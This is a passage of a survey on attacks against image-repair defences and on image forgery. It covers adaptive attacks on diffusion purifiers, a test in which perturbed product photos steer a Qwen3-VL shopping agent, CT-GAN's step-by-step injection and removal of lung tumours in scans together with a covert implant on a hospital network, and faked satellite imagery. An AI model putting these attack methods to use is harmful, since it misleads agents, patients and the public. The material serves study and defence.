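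Randomness also makes attacks harder, because each run of $T$ draws new noise and a perturbation that works for one draw may fail for the next. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many draws, as markpainting does with unknown masks. Zuo and Zeng calculate that Themis can choose from about $7.7\times10^{140}$ masks on a small picture, and they report strong resistance to adaptive attacks. The number of masks alone gives little protection, because an attacker doesn't have to guess the mask if the perturbation works for most of them.

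DiffPure's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, retested it on 512 small pictures with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The classifier's accuracy was 81.4% under BPDA, 71.3% under the attack that DiffPure's developers had used, and 51.1% under a stronger attack from 2023. It was 45.8% under an attack that used exact gradients averaged over 20 draws. Doubling the number of draws or steps made no real difference, which suggests that this last attack was near its limit.

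Computing exact gradients had been impractical because a long chain of denoising steps fills the computer's memory. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) store only the picture and noise at each step, then recompute the steps one at a time while working backwards. They measured 42.75% accuracy under attack for DiffPure, compared with 70.64% in its original evaluation.

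They also warn that randomness can make an attack look stronger than it is. If a researcher stops as soon as one random run gives a wrong answer, the attack may have succeeded by luck. Du and colleagues therefore scored each finished picture over 50 fresh runs.

Some purifiers run an optimisation to choose the cleaned picture. *TARO* (2026) points out that an attacker who treats the gradient inside that optimisation as a constant leaves out part of the calculation, so the test is not truly white-box.

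These results weaken the case for defences that passed only a BPDA test, since BPDA was the weakest of the attacks on DiffPure. Gupta and Rahtu cite resistance to BPDA as evidence for CIIDefence, and Wei and colleagues used BPDA for the adaptive AdvP and LaVAN attacks in the table above. Both groups' accuracy figures may be too high. The DiffPure results don't show by how much, because they concern faint perturbations and a purifier that doesn't cut out any part of the image.

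DisPatch's adaptive test has a different weakness. An attacker only needs the detector to fail on DisPatch's output, but Ma and colleagues did not optimise their patches directly for that. Their patches had to fool the unprotected detector and also keep their appearance through regeneration, and these two goals conflicted. Adding the second goal to one attack raised YOLOv3's score without a defence from 0.498 to 0.761, while its score with DisPatch stayed at about 0.91.

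### A November 2026 test on AI agents

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers on pages that an AI agent might read. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to pick a requested product from five on a web-shop page. The attacker could change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which was noticeable to people but left the product recognisable.

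The main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise to the areas that an attention map highlights than to the rest of the page, then denoises the page. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets, based on 200 clean pages and 60 attacked ones.

| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages, in points | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, fast version | 3.0 [−0.3, 6.5] | 87.5% [79.2, 94.2] | 57.5% [45.0, 70.0] |
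| Same, with more noise outside the highlighted areas | 5.3 [1.5, 9.3] | 89.2% [81.7, 95.8] | 80.8% [70.8, 90.0] |
| Equal noise everywhere | 4.0 [1.0, 7.5] | 85.0% [75.0, 93.3] | 50.8% [38.3, 63.3] |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 3.0 [1.0, 5.5] | 40.0% [28.3, 51.7] | 8.3% [1.7, 16.7] |

The fast version's accuracy fell by 30 points when the attacker knew the defence, but it was still far higher than with JPEG compression. Lin and colleagues describe the last column as an upper limit for the diffusion purifiers, since a better attack could lower it. In a check on 20 pages, they ran the attack for three times as many steps and added a restart. Accuracy fell from 95% to 80% with equal noise everywhere, but only from 97.5% to 95.0% with the fast version. Both figures for the fast version are hard to reconcile with its 57.5% on all 60 pages. The 20 pages may have been unusually easy, or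 the check may have left out part of the attack.

Trying to locate the attack didn't clearly help. Removing the attention map changed the fast version's accuracy by 3.3 points [−1.7, 9.2]. Another purifier, which estimates how much noise each picture needs, scored 18.3 points [8.3, 30.0] lower than adding a fixed amount of noise that reduced accuracy on clean pages equally. Its estimates barely rose for attacked photos because it treated the perturbations as ordinary content.

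Purification can also erase text the agent needs to read. When the researchers shrank photographs containing text to the diffusion model's usual 256 × 256 pixels, accuracy on questions about the text fell by 35.7 points [29.5, 42.0]. At full resolution, it fell by 4.0 points [0.5, 7.6].

One experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests how a completion defence might perform, although they blanked photos rather than cutting out and filling regions. The undefended agent was right 93.5% of the time when they blanked another product's photo, but only 21% of the time, about the same as guessing, when they blanked the requested product's photo. A completion defence could therefore work very well on these pages if it removed the attacked photo, but ruin the decision if it removed the wrong one.

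When a system has to read text, removing the right region may not help either. An attack that altered only the letters succeeded on 64% of pictures [50, 76], compared with 5% [1, 23] when it altered an equal area elsewhere. Cutting out the letters would remove the attack, but also the text the system needs to read.

### Could an attacker steer the repair?

DIFFender fills the hole from the pixels around it, and markpainting steered older inpainters by altering those pixels. An attacker could combine the two by placing an obvious decoy patch over the number on a speed limit sign. DIFFender would find the decoy and mask it, so the attacker would know roughly where the hole would be. A faint perturbation around the decoy could then push the inpainter towards a different number. In symbols, the attacker would look for

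$$\min_{\delta}\ L\Big(f\big((1-\hat{M})\odot(x+\delta)+\hat{M}\odot G((1-\hat{M})\odot(x+\delta),\,\hat{M},\,z,\,p)\big),\ y'\Big)\quad\text{subject to } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

where $y'$ is the answer they want. If the inpainter painted a clear 80 where the sign said 30, that would be a completion error.

The adaptive attacks on DIFFender changed only the patch, so they don't test this. The attack on DisPatch comes a little closer. Each checkerboard pass leaves half of the patch visible, so a patch that survives regeneration has influenced how its own area was filled in. But Ma and colleagues changed nothing outside the patch and didn't try to choose what the inpainter painted. In standard tests of CIIDefence and Themis, the inpainter used altered pixels to fill in the hidden areas, but the attacker had computed the changes to fool the classifier.

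Like a backdoor's trigger, the perturbation would be easier to add to an uploaded file than to deliver through a camera. DIFFender also draws fresh noise each time it fills a region, so the perturbation would have to work for most draws. These obstacles don't rule out the attack, and the evidence that perturbations can disrupt current inpainters is strong enough to justify testing it.

### Masking with a guarantee

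PatchCleanser defends classifiers with a fixed set of masks, chosen so that at least one will fully cover a patch of up to a given size, wherever it is. The classifier labels the picture once under each mask, and if all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. It doesn't look for the patch or fill in the masked area.

If the labels for the one-mask pictures differ, PatchCleanser takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every other mask to it in turn. If all of these two-mask pictures get that same minority label, PatchCleanser outputs it. If no minority label passes this test, PatchCleanser outputs the majority label.

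Suppose the classifier labels a clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, and an attacker adds one patch. Some mask $M^*$ covers the patch completely, so under that mask the classifier receives the same input as it would from the clean picture and gives the correct label. The masks therefore can't all agree on a wrong label. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks is $M^*$, which restores the correct label. If the majority is wrong, $M^*$ is in the minority, and its correct label passes. The final answer is correct in every case.

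This proof holds only if there is a single patch within the size limit and nothing else in the picture is changed. Under those conditions, no adaptive attack can break it for that picture, because it doesn't depend on gradients or on what the attacker knows. Sharma and colleagues say that certified defences (those with such a proof) are slower than others, and that none they knew of in 2023 offered any guarantee against several patches.

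ObjectSeeker, a certified masking defence for object detectors, has a guarantee that covers only one patch per picture, but an attacker can easily print more. Ma and colleagues tested it outside that guarantee, on two detectors with a patch on every person in the picture. Averaged over three attacks, the detectors scored 0.704 without a defence and 0.497 with ObjectSeeker. On clean pictures, ObjectSeeker lowered the average from 0.954 to 0.901.

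A guarantee like PatchCleanser's would still hold with the holes filled in, as long as the inpainter always gives the same output for the same input. Once a mask covers the patch, such an inpainter fills the hole as it would in the clean picture. The classifier might also meet the two-mask condition more often, since it would no longer have to classify pictures with blank areas. DIFFender can't offer this guarantee because its mask depends on the picture, so the attacker can influence what the mask removes.

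## Altered medical scans, satellite images and submitted photographs

Doctors plan surgery from CT scans, and analysts follow wars through satellite pictures. An attacker can alter this evidence by filling in a region to add or remove what people are looking for. A convincing tumour or patch of empty ground is enough to mislead them, without the faint noise used to confuse a recogniser.

### Adding and removing lung cancer

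In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) followed this kind of attack from altering a scan to the diagnosis. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices that together form a three-dimensional picture. Lung cancer often appears on the scan as a nodule, a round mass of tissue. Most nodules under 8 mm across are harmless, but larger ones may be cancer.

The team trained one inpainting network only on nodules between 10 and 16 mm across, so it fills any hole with a large nodule. They trained another only on harmless specks under 3 mm, so it fills any hole with tissue that looks healthy. The attacker adds or removes a nodule by choosing the network, and doesn't need a prompt or a classifier's gradient. Each network took 26 hours to train on one graphics card, using a free collection of 888 scans.

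The program then works without supervision:

1. Choose a place. To add cancer, it can pick a random point near the middle of a lung, which worked in 99.1% of the 888 scans. To remove cancer, it runs a nodule detector and takes the largest nodule.
2. Cut out a small block around that point and rescale it to 32 × 32 × 32 voxels (three-dimensional pixels).
3. Raise the contrast, which helps the network reproduce subtle anatomy.
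4. Blank out the central 16 × 16 × 16 voxels and fill them from the surrounding tissue.
5. Undo the contrast and scaling, add noise that matches the scan's own grain, and blend the block back in.
6. Repeat until the scan has up to four new nodules, or until no nodule over 3 mm remains.

Each hole holds 4,096 voxels, in a scan that can have more than 150 million.

The blending in step 5 uses tissue density. If $g$ is the density of a generated voxel and $o$ that of the original, the final value is

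$$w\,g+(1-w)\,o,\qquad w=\frac{k}{1+e^{-(g+500)/70}}$$

where $k$ falls from 1 at the centre of the block towards 0 at its edge. Density is in Hounsfield units, on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. At the centre, a generated voxel as dense as water gets a weight of 0.999, and one at −850, which is mostly air, gets 0.007. The new nodule therefore replaces what was there, while the airy tissue around it stays original. Applied literally to a removal, the formula would put the nodule back, since the generated tissue is mostly air. The program presumably blends removals in some other way.

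### The radiologists' diagnoses

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 100 complete scans, 70 tampered and 30 authentic. They spent about ten minutes on each. For the first 80 scans, they didn't know that anyone had altered the scans. Mirsky and colleagues gave the same scans to the program that won a million-dollar lung cancer screening competition in 2017.

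The table counts patients in this blind part of the trial.

| Scans | Diagnosis counted | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | Screening program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | Cancer | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | Healthy | 28 | 27 | 26 | 26 |
| 10 authentic, with cancer | Cancer | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 authentic, healthy | Healthy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

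The authentic scans served as the control. The readers made one mistake in 80 readings of these scans, so their errors on the altered scans came from the tampering.

In their summary of the trial, Mirsky and colleagues say that radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with injected nodules and called 94% of those with removed nodules healthy, and that the program was wrong about every tampered patient. The counts support the 99% figure. For removals, however, the radiologists called 90% of patients healthy (81 of 90 readings), or 95% if one counts nodules, and the program still found cancer in four of the 30 patients. These differences don't change the conclusion much.

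The radiologists agreed that about a third of the injected nodules called for immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all of them needed follow-up. Afterwards, only one of the three radiologists mentioned anything odd, some noise where the program had removed a nodule.

For the last 20 scans, the researchers explained the attack and asked the radiologists to find the fakes. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with injections and 87% of those with removals. The paper also gives higher figures, 70% and 90%, which seem to include the screening program's results. If the program was wrong every time, including it would raise the errors from 9 in 15 readings to 14 in 20 for injections, and from 13 in 15 to 18 in 20 for removals.

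A warning therefore helped with added cancer but hardly at all with removed cancer. This makes sense because a suspicious radiologist can examine a nodule closely but doesn't know where to look for a missing one. Between them, the three radiologists found only two of 30 removals and reported five removals that hadn't happened. This part of the trial used only five scans of each kind, so the percentages are rough.

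Copying a real tumour into the scan worked much worse than generating one with CT-GAN. The researchers pasted nodules from other patients into ten healthy scans and mixed them with ten authentic ones. One radiologist, who knew about the attack, identified all ten fakes but also called three authentic scans fake. The pasted nodules cut across airways and had the wrong grain. CT-GAN avoids this because it generates the nodule from the tissue around the hole. Mirsky and colleagues compare the pasting test with CT-GAN's near-perfect success in the blind trial, but the fairer comparison is with its 60% success in the trial where the radiologists also knew about the attack.

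All of these are completion errors, because the altered scan does show a nodule or healthy-looking tissue. Mirsky and colleagues call this an adversarial attack on the screening program, but they did not use the program's weights or outputs to design the filled-in regions.

The trial was small, and the radiologists read scans from the same collection as the training data. The networks might do worse on scans from an unfamiliar machine.

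### Getting into the hospital

An attacker also has to get access to the scan before the radiologist sees it. Mirsky and colleagues tested this separately, with a hospital's permission. One of them waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then connected a cheap miniature computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the hospital network and hid it under a floor panel. Installation took 30 seconds. The team could then control the device by Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

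The researchers scanned a medical dummy and used a device to intercept the pictures, which crossed the network unencrypted. Within ten minutes, the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The company that supplied the hospital's imaging software had over 2,000 installations worldwide and said its customers didn't encrypt this traffic because it wasn't common practice. A scanner can also sign its files digitally so that later changes can be detected, but the researchers had never seen a hospital use this feature.

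No patient received a diagnosis from an altered scan in either test. Together, the tests are strong evidence that the attack was feasible in 2019, but they don't show whether anyone has carried it out. Mirsky and colleagues list possible motives, including forcing a political candidate to step down and extorting a hospital by altering a few scans and charging it to learn which ones.

### Objects in satellite images

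An attacker can hide an object in a satellite image by replacing it with plausible ground. Mansourifar and Simske (2023) did this in *GAN-Based Object Removal in High-Resolution Satellite Images*, using a network trained on a single image. They cut the image into squares of 256 × 256 pixels, reduced each square to a drawing of its edges, and trained the network to turn the drawings back into pictures. A user can then remove an aircraft by erasing its outline from the drawing, and the network generates ground in its place.

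Training on one image helps here, although it would normally be a weakness because the network memorises the image and performs badly on anything new. Most of the pixels in the image are background, so the network tends to produce background wherever the drawing is empty. However, it redraws the entire square, including the parts that nobody wanted to change.

Mansourifar and Simske ran Amazon's recognition service on four altered images to check for this damage. It still reported an airplane in all four, with 88% to 99% confidence. This suggests the remaining objects stayed recognizable after the redrawing, but the test doesn't measure how often a detector misses the removed ones. Two simple classifiers also failed to separate the forged images from authentic ones, though the training set had only 162 forgeries.

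Adding an object is harder because it must be the right size. Cars are all about the same length, and an analyst who knows the scale of the image can measure them. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset*, used a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had fine-tuned on satellite pictures. The model takes a base image, a mask and a reference picture of the object to insert. By default, it stretches the object to fill the mask, and it gives poor results unless the mask covers 15% to 30% of the picture.

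To deal with both problems, the team made the mask the same size in metres as the object in the reference picture, then cropped the base image so that the mask took up the right share of it. After running the model, they pasted the filled part back into the full image.

Their benchmark, published in August 2026, has 60 images, of which 30 are authentic. Ten of the others have a random rectangle pasted in from another image, ten have a carefully placed object pasted in, and only ten have a region filled by the diffusion model. Some of these fills add a building or an aircraft, while others add a field or bare ground. Each image comes with a map of the altered pixels. RSFAKE-1M, a much larger collection, has no such maps for its inpainted examples.

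Ten inpainted images are too few to measure a detector's accuracy precisely. If a detector found all ten, its actual success rate could still be as low as 69%, using a 95% confidence interval. If it raised no false alarms on the 30 authentic images, its actual false alarm rate could still be nearly 12%. Arndt and colleagues acknowledge that the set is small and took a lot of manual work, and recommend it for evaluating detectors, not for training them. The forgeries are realistic, but they didn't run a detector or a recogniser on the set, so it provides no evidence yet about which people or systems the forgeries fool.

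### When filling in the ground is routine

Clouds often cover part of a satellite image, and cloud-removal software fills in the ground below. This is ordinary image completion, meant to make the image more useful, and involves no attacker.

In *An Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* (2022), Abady, Cannas and colleagues count cloud removal among the methods that create data the sensor didn't record. They regard the resulting images as non-genuine even when the purpose is harmless, and argue that users should know where the images came from. This is sensible advice, because someone may later use the image to count ships or measure a forest, and a painted patch of sea doesn't show any ships that were under the cloud.

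How much the software can recover depends on the thickness of the cloud and on what other data it receives. The image carries traces of the ground only if the cloud is thin enough to let some light through. Radar satellites can record the ground through cloud and in darkness, so their data adds real information about the hidden area. An earlier photograph also helps, but it shows the ground as it was then. Europe's twin Sentinel-2 satellites revisit the same places about every five days, and a ship could easily leave in that time.

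Filling from earlier pictures can also bias a measurement. Suppose loggers clear 100 hectares of forest, cloud covers 30% of the cleared land, and the software fills the gaps from last month's picture, taken before the clearing. The completed image will show only 70 hectares of clearing, and the other 30 will look like standing forest. If the software also provides the cloud mask, an analyst can see which areas were filled, report 70 hectares of clearing in the visible part, and leave the rest unknown.

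### Clouds and fog as attacks

Because clouds are so common in satellite images, an attacker can also hide an adversarial perturbation in one. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, create a cloudy image from a clear one $x$ with

$$x_{\text{cloudy}}=x\odot E\odot(1-K)+K$$

where $K$ is the density of the cloud at each pixel, between 0 and 1, and $E$ adjusts the exposure. They start from a random cloud, then change $K$ by up to 0.03 and $E$ by up to 0.06, following the gradient that most harms a detector. A second network, trained to tell ordinary clouds from adversarial ones, keeps the result looking natural.

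The detectors in this test mark the pixels of objects that stand out, such as ships, aircraft and buildings. The researchers computed the attack on one of them, DAFNet, and reused it on three others. They also trained a network called DefenseNet to remove the cloud before detection. The scores are F-measures, which combine the share of marked pixels that are correct with the share of object pixels found, and a perfect score is 1.

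| Detector | Clear image | Ordinary cloud | Adversarial cloud | Adversarial cloud, after DefenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAFNet | 0.905 | 0.825 | 0.257 | 0.823 |
| RRNet | 0.909 | 0.835 | 0.748 | 0.837 |
| BasNet | 0.807 | 0.727 | 0.640 | 0.750 |
| U²Net | 0.789 | 0.617 | 0.550 | 0.764 |

An ordinary cloud lowers DAFNet's score by 0.08, and the adversarial cloud lowers it by another 0.57. For the other three detectors, the additional drop is less than 0.09, so an attacker without access to the target detector can do little more damage than an ordinary cloud would.

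On images with adversarial clouds, DefenseNet returns DAFNet almost exactly to its score under an ordinary cloud. But when DefenseNet processed images with ordinary clouds, DAFNet's score fell from 0.825 to 0.775, probably because the researchers had trained DefenseNet only on adversarial clouds. A version of DefenseNet built on an existing haze-removal network avoided this loss, and DAFNet scored 0.832. This version looks like the better choice, since most clouds over a monitoring site are ordinary.

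DefenseNet did less well against other attacks, which add noise to a cloudy image but don't disguise it as cloud. After one such attack, it raised DAFNet's score from 0.138 to 0.724, but after another, only from 0.133 to 0.327. Sun and colleagues computed all the attacks on the detectors alone, so they didn't test an adaptive attack, which would probably lower the scores. Such an attack might even make the cloud remover add or erase a ship.

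The clouds in this test were also partly transparent, so DefenseNet could use traces of the ground that showed through. It couldn't recover a ship under a cloud with $K=1$, because $x$ then disappears from the formula.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, object that these clouds contain unnatural noise and cover the whole image, and that designing them requires the detector's gradients. (This isn't the team that developed DisPatch.) Their method describes a cloud by a short list of numbers that control its shape, mixture of scales and thickness. It tries many lists, checks the classifier's class probabilities for each, and generates new lists from the most successful ones. It doesn't need gradients, but it must be able to query the classifier repeatedly.

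Fog seems to transfer to other models better than Sun and colleagues' clouds, although the tasks differ. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), Zhuang, Xie and colleagues attack classifiers that label a whole satellite image as a harbour, forest or golf course. Their method, FogFool, generates smooth random patterns at six scales and adjusts them over 20 steps, smoothing the fog after each step. They designed the fog using three classifiers and tested it on five others. It changed the label in 51.6% of cases on one collection of images and 83.7% on another.

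The second figure is high, but two of the five unseen classifiers are larger versions of ones used to design the fog. The fog is also thick. It makes up 60% of the final image, so a difference of 100 brightness levels between two points on the ground shrinks to 40, apart from any variation in the fog itself. By comparison, photo-protection methods usually change pixel values by no more than about 16 levels. Even so, random fog of the same density left most classifiers with over 90% of their normal accuracy, so the design of the fog matters more than its thickness.

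Broad patterns may also be harder to remove. Zhuang and colleagues report that FogFool holds up well against JPEG compression and filtering, which weakened markpainting.

In all of these attacks, the attacker edits the image file between the satellite and the classifier, for instance during transmission. Despite their names, the attacks put nothing in the sky. An attacker who can edit the file could also paint out the ship, which would fool people as well as software.

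### Altered satellite images in the news

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the US and Israel, the Iranian newspaper *Tehran Times* posted two satellite images on X that supposedly showed an American radar site in Qatar before and after its destruction. According to The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, researchers found that the second was an AI-altered version of a 2025 Google Earth image, and that the base was in Bahrain. One clue was a row of cars parked in exactly the same positions in both images, as would happen if an edit changed the buildings but kept their surroundings.

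The picture drew millions of views as it spread in several languages. Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war* cites a Financial Times analysis in which real satellite pictures from Planet Labs also showed damage to the American system. A reader who learned that the first picture was fake could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the attack had done no damage.

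Some fake satellite images are generated entirely by AI rather than altered from real ones. In April 2026, a picture of a burning American base in Kuwait circulated on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* reports that it contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to pictures made or edited with its AI tools. The watermark alone doesn't show whether the picture was generated or edited. Full Fact concluded that the whole picture was probably generated, because the layout didn't match any American base it checked in Kuwait. When an image has been altered, investigators can look for the original and compare the two to see what changed.

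People were hiding things in overhead images long before this. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026), a newsletter on investigating with public sources, collects several cases. In 2013, a researcher bought an aerial photograph of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands and found trees, fields and invented roads where the weapons storage area should have been. In August 2026, the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that squares of copied forest covered a Russian military site near St Petersburg on Yandex Maps. The repeated trees revealed the edit, and other map services showed the buildings. Strick notes that a generative model could have left less obvious traces. Doctored images of damage also circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

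On July 30, 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place, type a sentence and receive an altered picture of it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda shows a fake Russian missile silo that he created beside a real one. According to Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* (2026), a reporter added a blast crater to an image of Los Angeles. Google withdrew the feature the next day and promised stronger safeguards before its return.

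Most of the published examples came from researchers and journalists testing the tool. However, GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies pictures of conflicts, said people were already using the tool to create fake military positions and relabel buildings as schools (ETV Bharat, *Google Rolls Back AI Feature That Generated Fake Satellite Images In Seconds*, 2026).

Google defended the feature by saying that the altered pictures never appeared in the main version of Google Earth and that all carried the SynthID watermark. According to PetaPixel's *Google Earth Pulls AI Image Generator After Users Created Misleading Images* (2026), the BBC found that checking for the watermark worked on these pictures, but the BBC could also trick Google's Gemini into calling them real. Korda's more basic objection is that someone scrolling past a shocking picture is unlikely to stop and check it for a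 watermark.

The documented harm is that false pictures reached large audiences, some people believed them, and investigators had to spend time disproving them. Brady Africk, who researches satellite imagery, warned in comments to AFP that such pictures could sway opinion on whether to go to war or move financial markets. Korda doubts that the images alone would start wars or influence targeting, and worries more about panic and confusion. None of the reports describes a detector or classifier processing an altered image and triggering a decision.

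Independent pictures exposed several of these fakes. During an attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, the satellite company Vantor used its own imagery to show that pictures of a burning terminal were fake. Such checks are possible because several companies and governments photograph the same places.

### Photographs and scans that people submit

Someone who submits a picture to support their own claim already has the file and could benefit from altering it, and there may be no second picture to compare it with. Mirsky and colleagues describe how this could work with medical scans. A fraudster buys disability insurance, stages a car accident, complains of symptoms, and adds a small brain haemorrhage or a spinal fracture to the resulting scan. The fraudster wouldn't necessarily have to break into a network, because patients sometimes carry their scans to a hospital on a disc.

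This is a hypothetical scenario, not a case the researchers found. Their radiologists judged only lung nodules. CT-GAN also produced a convincing brain tumour in an MRI scan, but no radiologist assessed it. Faking a haemorrhage or fracture would require training examples of that condition.

The Department of Homeland Security's poor results for identity document checks don't measure how often applicants submit altered documents or how many alterations involve a generative model.

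For camera footage, the documented cases are the filled-in faces from the Minneapolis and Charlie Kirk shootings. The footage was authentic, and nobody had altered it to support a claim. The pictures became misleading only when viewers tried to get more detail from them than the cameras had captured.

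## Finding the filled-in region afterwards

Without a second photograph for comparison, an investigator can still look for traces that the inpainting left in the pixels. Forensic detectors automate this search. Some produce a single result for the whole picture, while others mark the pixels that someone altered or generated, which is called localisation. The tests below use edits meant to look right to people, not fillings designed to fool a recognition system.

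### Traces in the pixels

Small irregularities in a camera's sensor leave the same faint noise pattern on every photograph it takes. A generated region lacks this pattern, so the noise breaks off at the region's edge. The localiser TruFor searches for such breaks using Noiseprint++, a network that suppresses a picture's content and brings out the noise typical of a camera model. Another localiser, CAT-Net, searches for inconsistent traces of JPEG compression.

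The encoder and decoder of a diffusion model leave a different trace. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain it with a standard identity. An autoencoder trained to minimise squared error returns roughly the average of all the pictures $x$ that share the same compressed code $z$. The variation among pictures splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(x)=\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(x\mid z)\big]$$

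Encoding and decoding a picture keeps the part that the code can represent and removes the rest. Sensor noise is random and the code has no room for it, so almost all of it is lost. The decoded picture therefore has weaker fine detail than a photograph, even in areas that nobody edited. Modern autoencoders aren't trained on squared error alone, but the researchers still measured this weakening in them.

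The diffusion process also leaves statistical patterns in the content it generates, and these differ from model to model. They are the most direct evidence of which region was filled in, but they are hard to isolate because the autoencoder's trace lies on top of them.

### Pasted back or regenerated

Some programs paste the filling into the original photograph, as the completion formula does with its $(1-M)\odot x$ term, while others return the decoder's whole output. The two pictures can look identical but contain different evidence of the filling.

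In a pasted picture, the camera noise is intact everywhere except in the hole, so a localiser has a clear boundary to find. Regenerating the picture removes the camera noise everywhere, and that boundary with it, although a detector can still easily tell that the picture went through a generative model.

In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) measured the difference. They made about 272,000 altered versions of 3,124 photographs, using Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, Adobe Firefly and three versions of FLUX.1, and saved many of them in both forms. The table shows average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

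| Localiser | Pasted | Regenerated |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Five other localisers scored below 0.2 on both.

Detectors that judge the whole picture have the opposite problem. They consistently fail on pasted pictures, so Mareen and colleagues tested them only on regenerated ones. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random altered picture higher than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. B-Free, one of the strongest detectors, had an AUC of 1.00 on object edits made with Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, and 0.85 to 0.88 on those made with FLUX.1.

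### Detectors that read the background

A detector trained on wholly generated images can score well on regenerated pictures without detecting the filling itself. Nebioglu and colleagues tested for this with a step they call inpainting exchange, in which they pasted the original pixels back into regenerated pictures everywhere outside the hole and left the filling unchanged. A detector that recognised the filling should have done equally well on both versions.

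Most detectors did far worse. On a test where half the pictures were real, the accuracy of the detector Corvi2023 fell from 94.2% to 55.4%. The accuracy of two commercial services, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, fell from over 91% to about 55%, on samples of 1,000 images each.

The researchers then varied the hole and its surroundings separately. The last column shows how often Corvi2023 called each kind of picture fake.

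| Picture | Inside the hole | Outside the hole | Called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | Original | Original | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder | Decoded original | Decoded original | 91% |
| Regenerated picture with the real content put back | Original | Decoded original | 88% |
| Regenerated picture | Generated | Decoded original | 89% |
| Exchanged picture | Generated | Original | 11% |

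Replacing the generated content with real content hardly changed Corvi2023's results, while restoring the background nearly eliminated its detections. This is convincing evidence that Corvi2023 relies on the autoencoder's trace. It flagged only 10% of RePaint's fillings, which never go through an autoencoder.

B-Free did better, with 81.1% accuracy on exchanged pictures. Nebioglu and colleagues call this misleading because its performance drops to 56% on pictures where the hole covers a fifth of the area or less, which make up 76% of the set. The 56% fits the overall accuracy if it is the share of altered pictures that B-Free caught. It can't be B-Free's accuracy on those pictures, because even a perfect score on all the others would then give an overall accuracy of only 67%. B-Free's published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of real pictures, so catching 56% of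 altered ones would be much better than guessing.

A similar problem affects their reading of a study with 153 people. The participants recognised 63.8% of regenerated pictures and 56.2% of exchanged ones as altered. The researchers describe the second figure as close to guessing, but participants called only 28.4% of real photographs altered, so they could tell exchanged pictures from real ones to some extent. Their average success on real and exchanged pictures was 64%, better than that of the commercial services.

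Photoshop's Generative Fill already keeps the original background, as inpainting exchange does, and other popular tools offer this as an option. Recent editing tools that accept a brushed mask and leave everything outside it intact should produce similar pictures. Detectors that rely on the background will become less useful as more tools preserve it.

Nebioglu and colleagues write that camera-noise methods also fail on exchanged pictures, because the background has its camera noise again. That makes sense for methods that check the picture as a whole, but a localiser looks for the region where the noise is missing, and TruFor's score of 0.75 on pasted pictures shows that it can often find one.

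### DinoLizer

Doi, Itier and colleagues (2025), in *DinoLizer*, designed a localiser that treats the autoencoder's trace as a separate category. It works as follows:

1. Cut the picture into overlapping windows of 504 × 504 pixels, moving 128 pixels at a time. Enlarge small pictures first, so that there are at least 25 windows.
2. Run each window through DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, which converts every patch of 14 × 14 pixels into a list of numbers, $h_i$.
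3. Use one linear layer to score each patch as original, autoencoded or generated, with probabilities $p_i=\text{softmax}(Wh_i+b)$.
4. Add up the scores from all the windows that cover a pixel, and mark the pixel if its probability of being generated is above 0.5.

Training usually uses only two categories, altered and unaltered. In a regenerated picture, the surroundings are labelled unaltered because they show the same scene, but both they and the filling carry the autoencoder's trace. The network therefore has to learn to treat the same trace as evidence for both categories. Adding a third category removes this conflict. It raised the average F1 from 0.60 to 0.64, and from 0.50 to 0.58 in a version where DINOv2's weights stayed fixed.

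Over nine test sets, DinoLizer averaged 0.64 and TruFor, the next best, averaged 0.41. On FOSSIL, the researchers' own set, nearly all of DinoLizer's advantage came from regenerated pictures, where it scored 0.53 and TruFor scored 0.16. On the pasted pictures, DinoLizer scored 0.72 and TruFor 0.71. Doi and colleagues used the other localisers as released, without retraining them on diffusion fillings, so some of DinoLizer's lead may come from its training data rather than its design.

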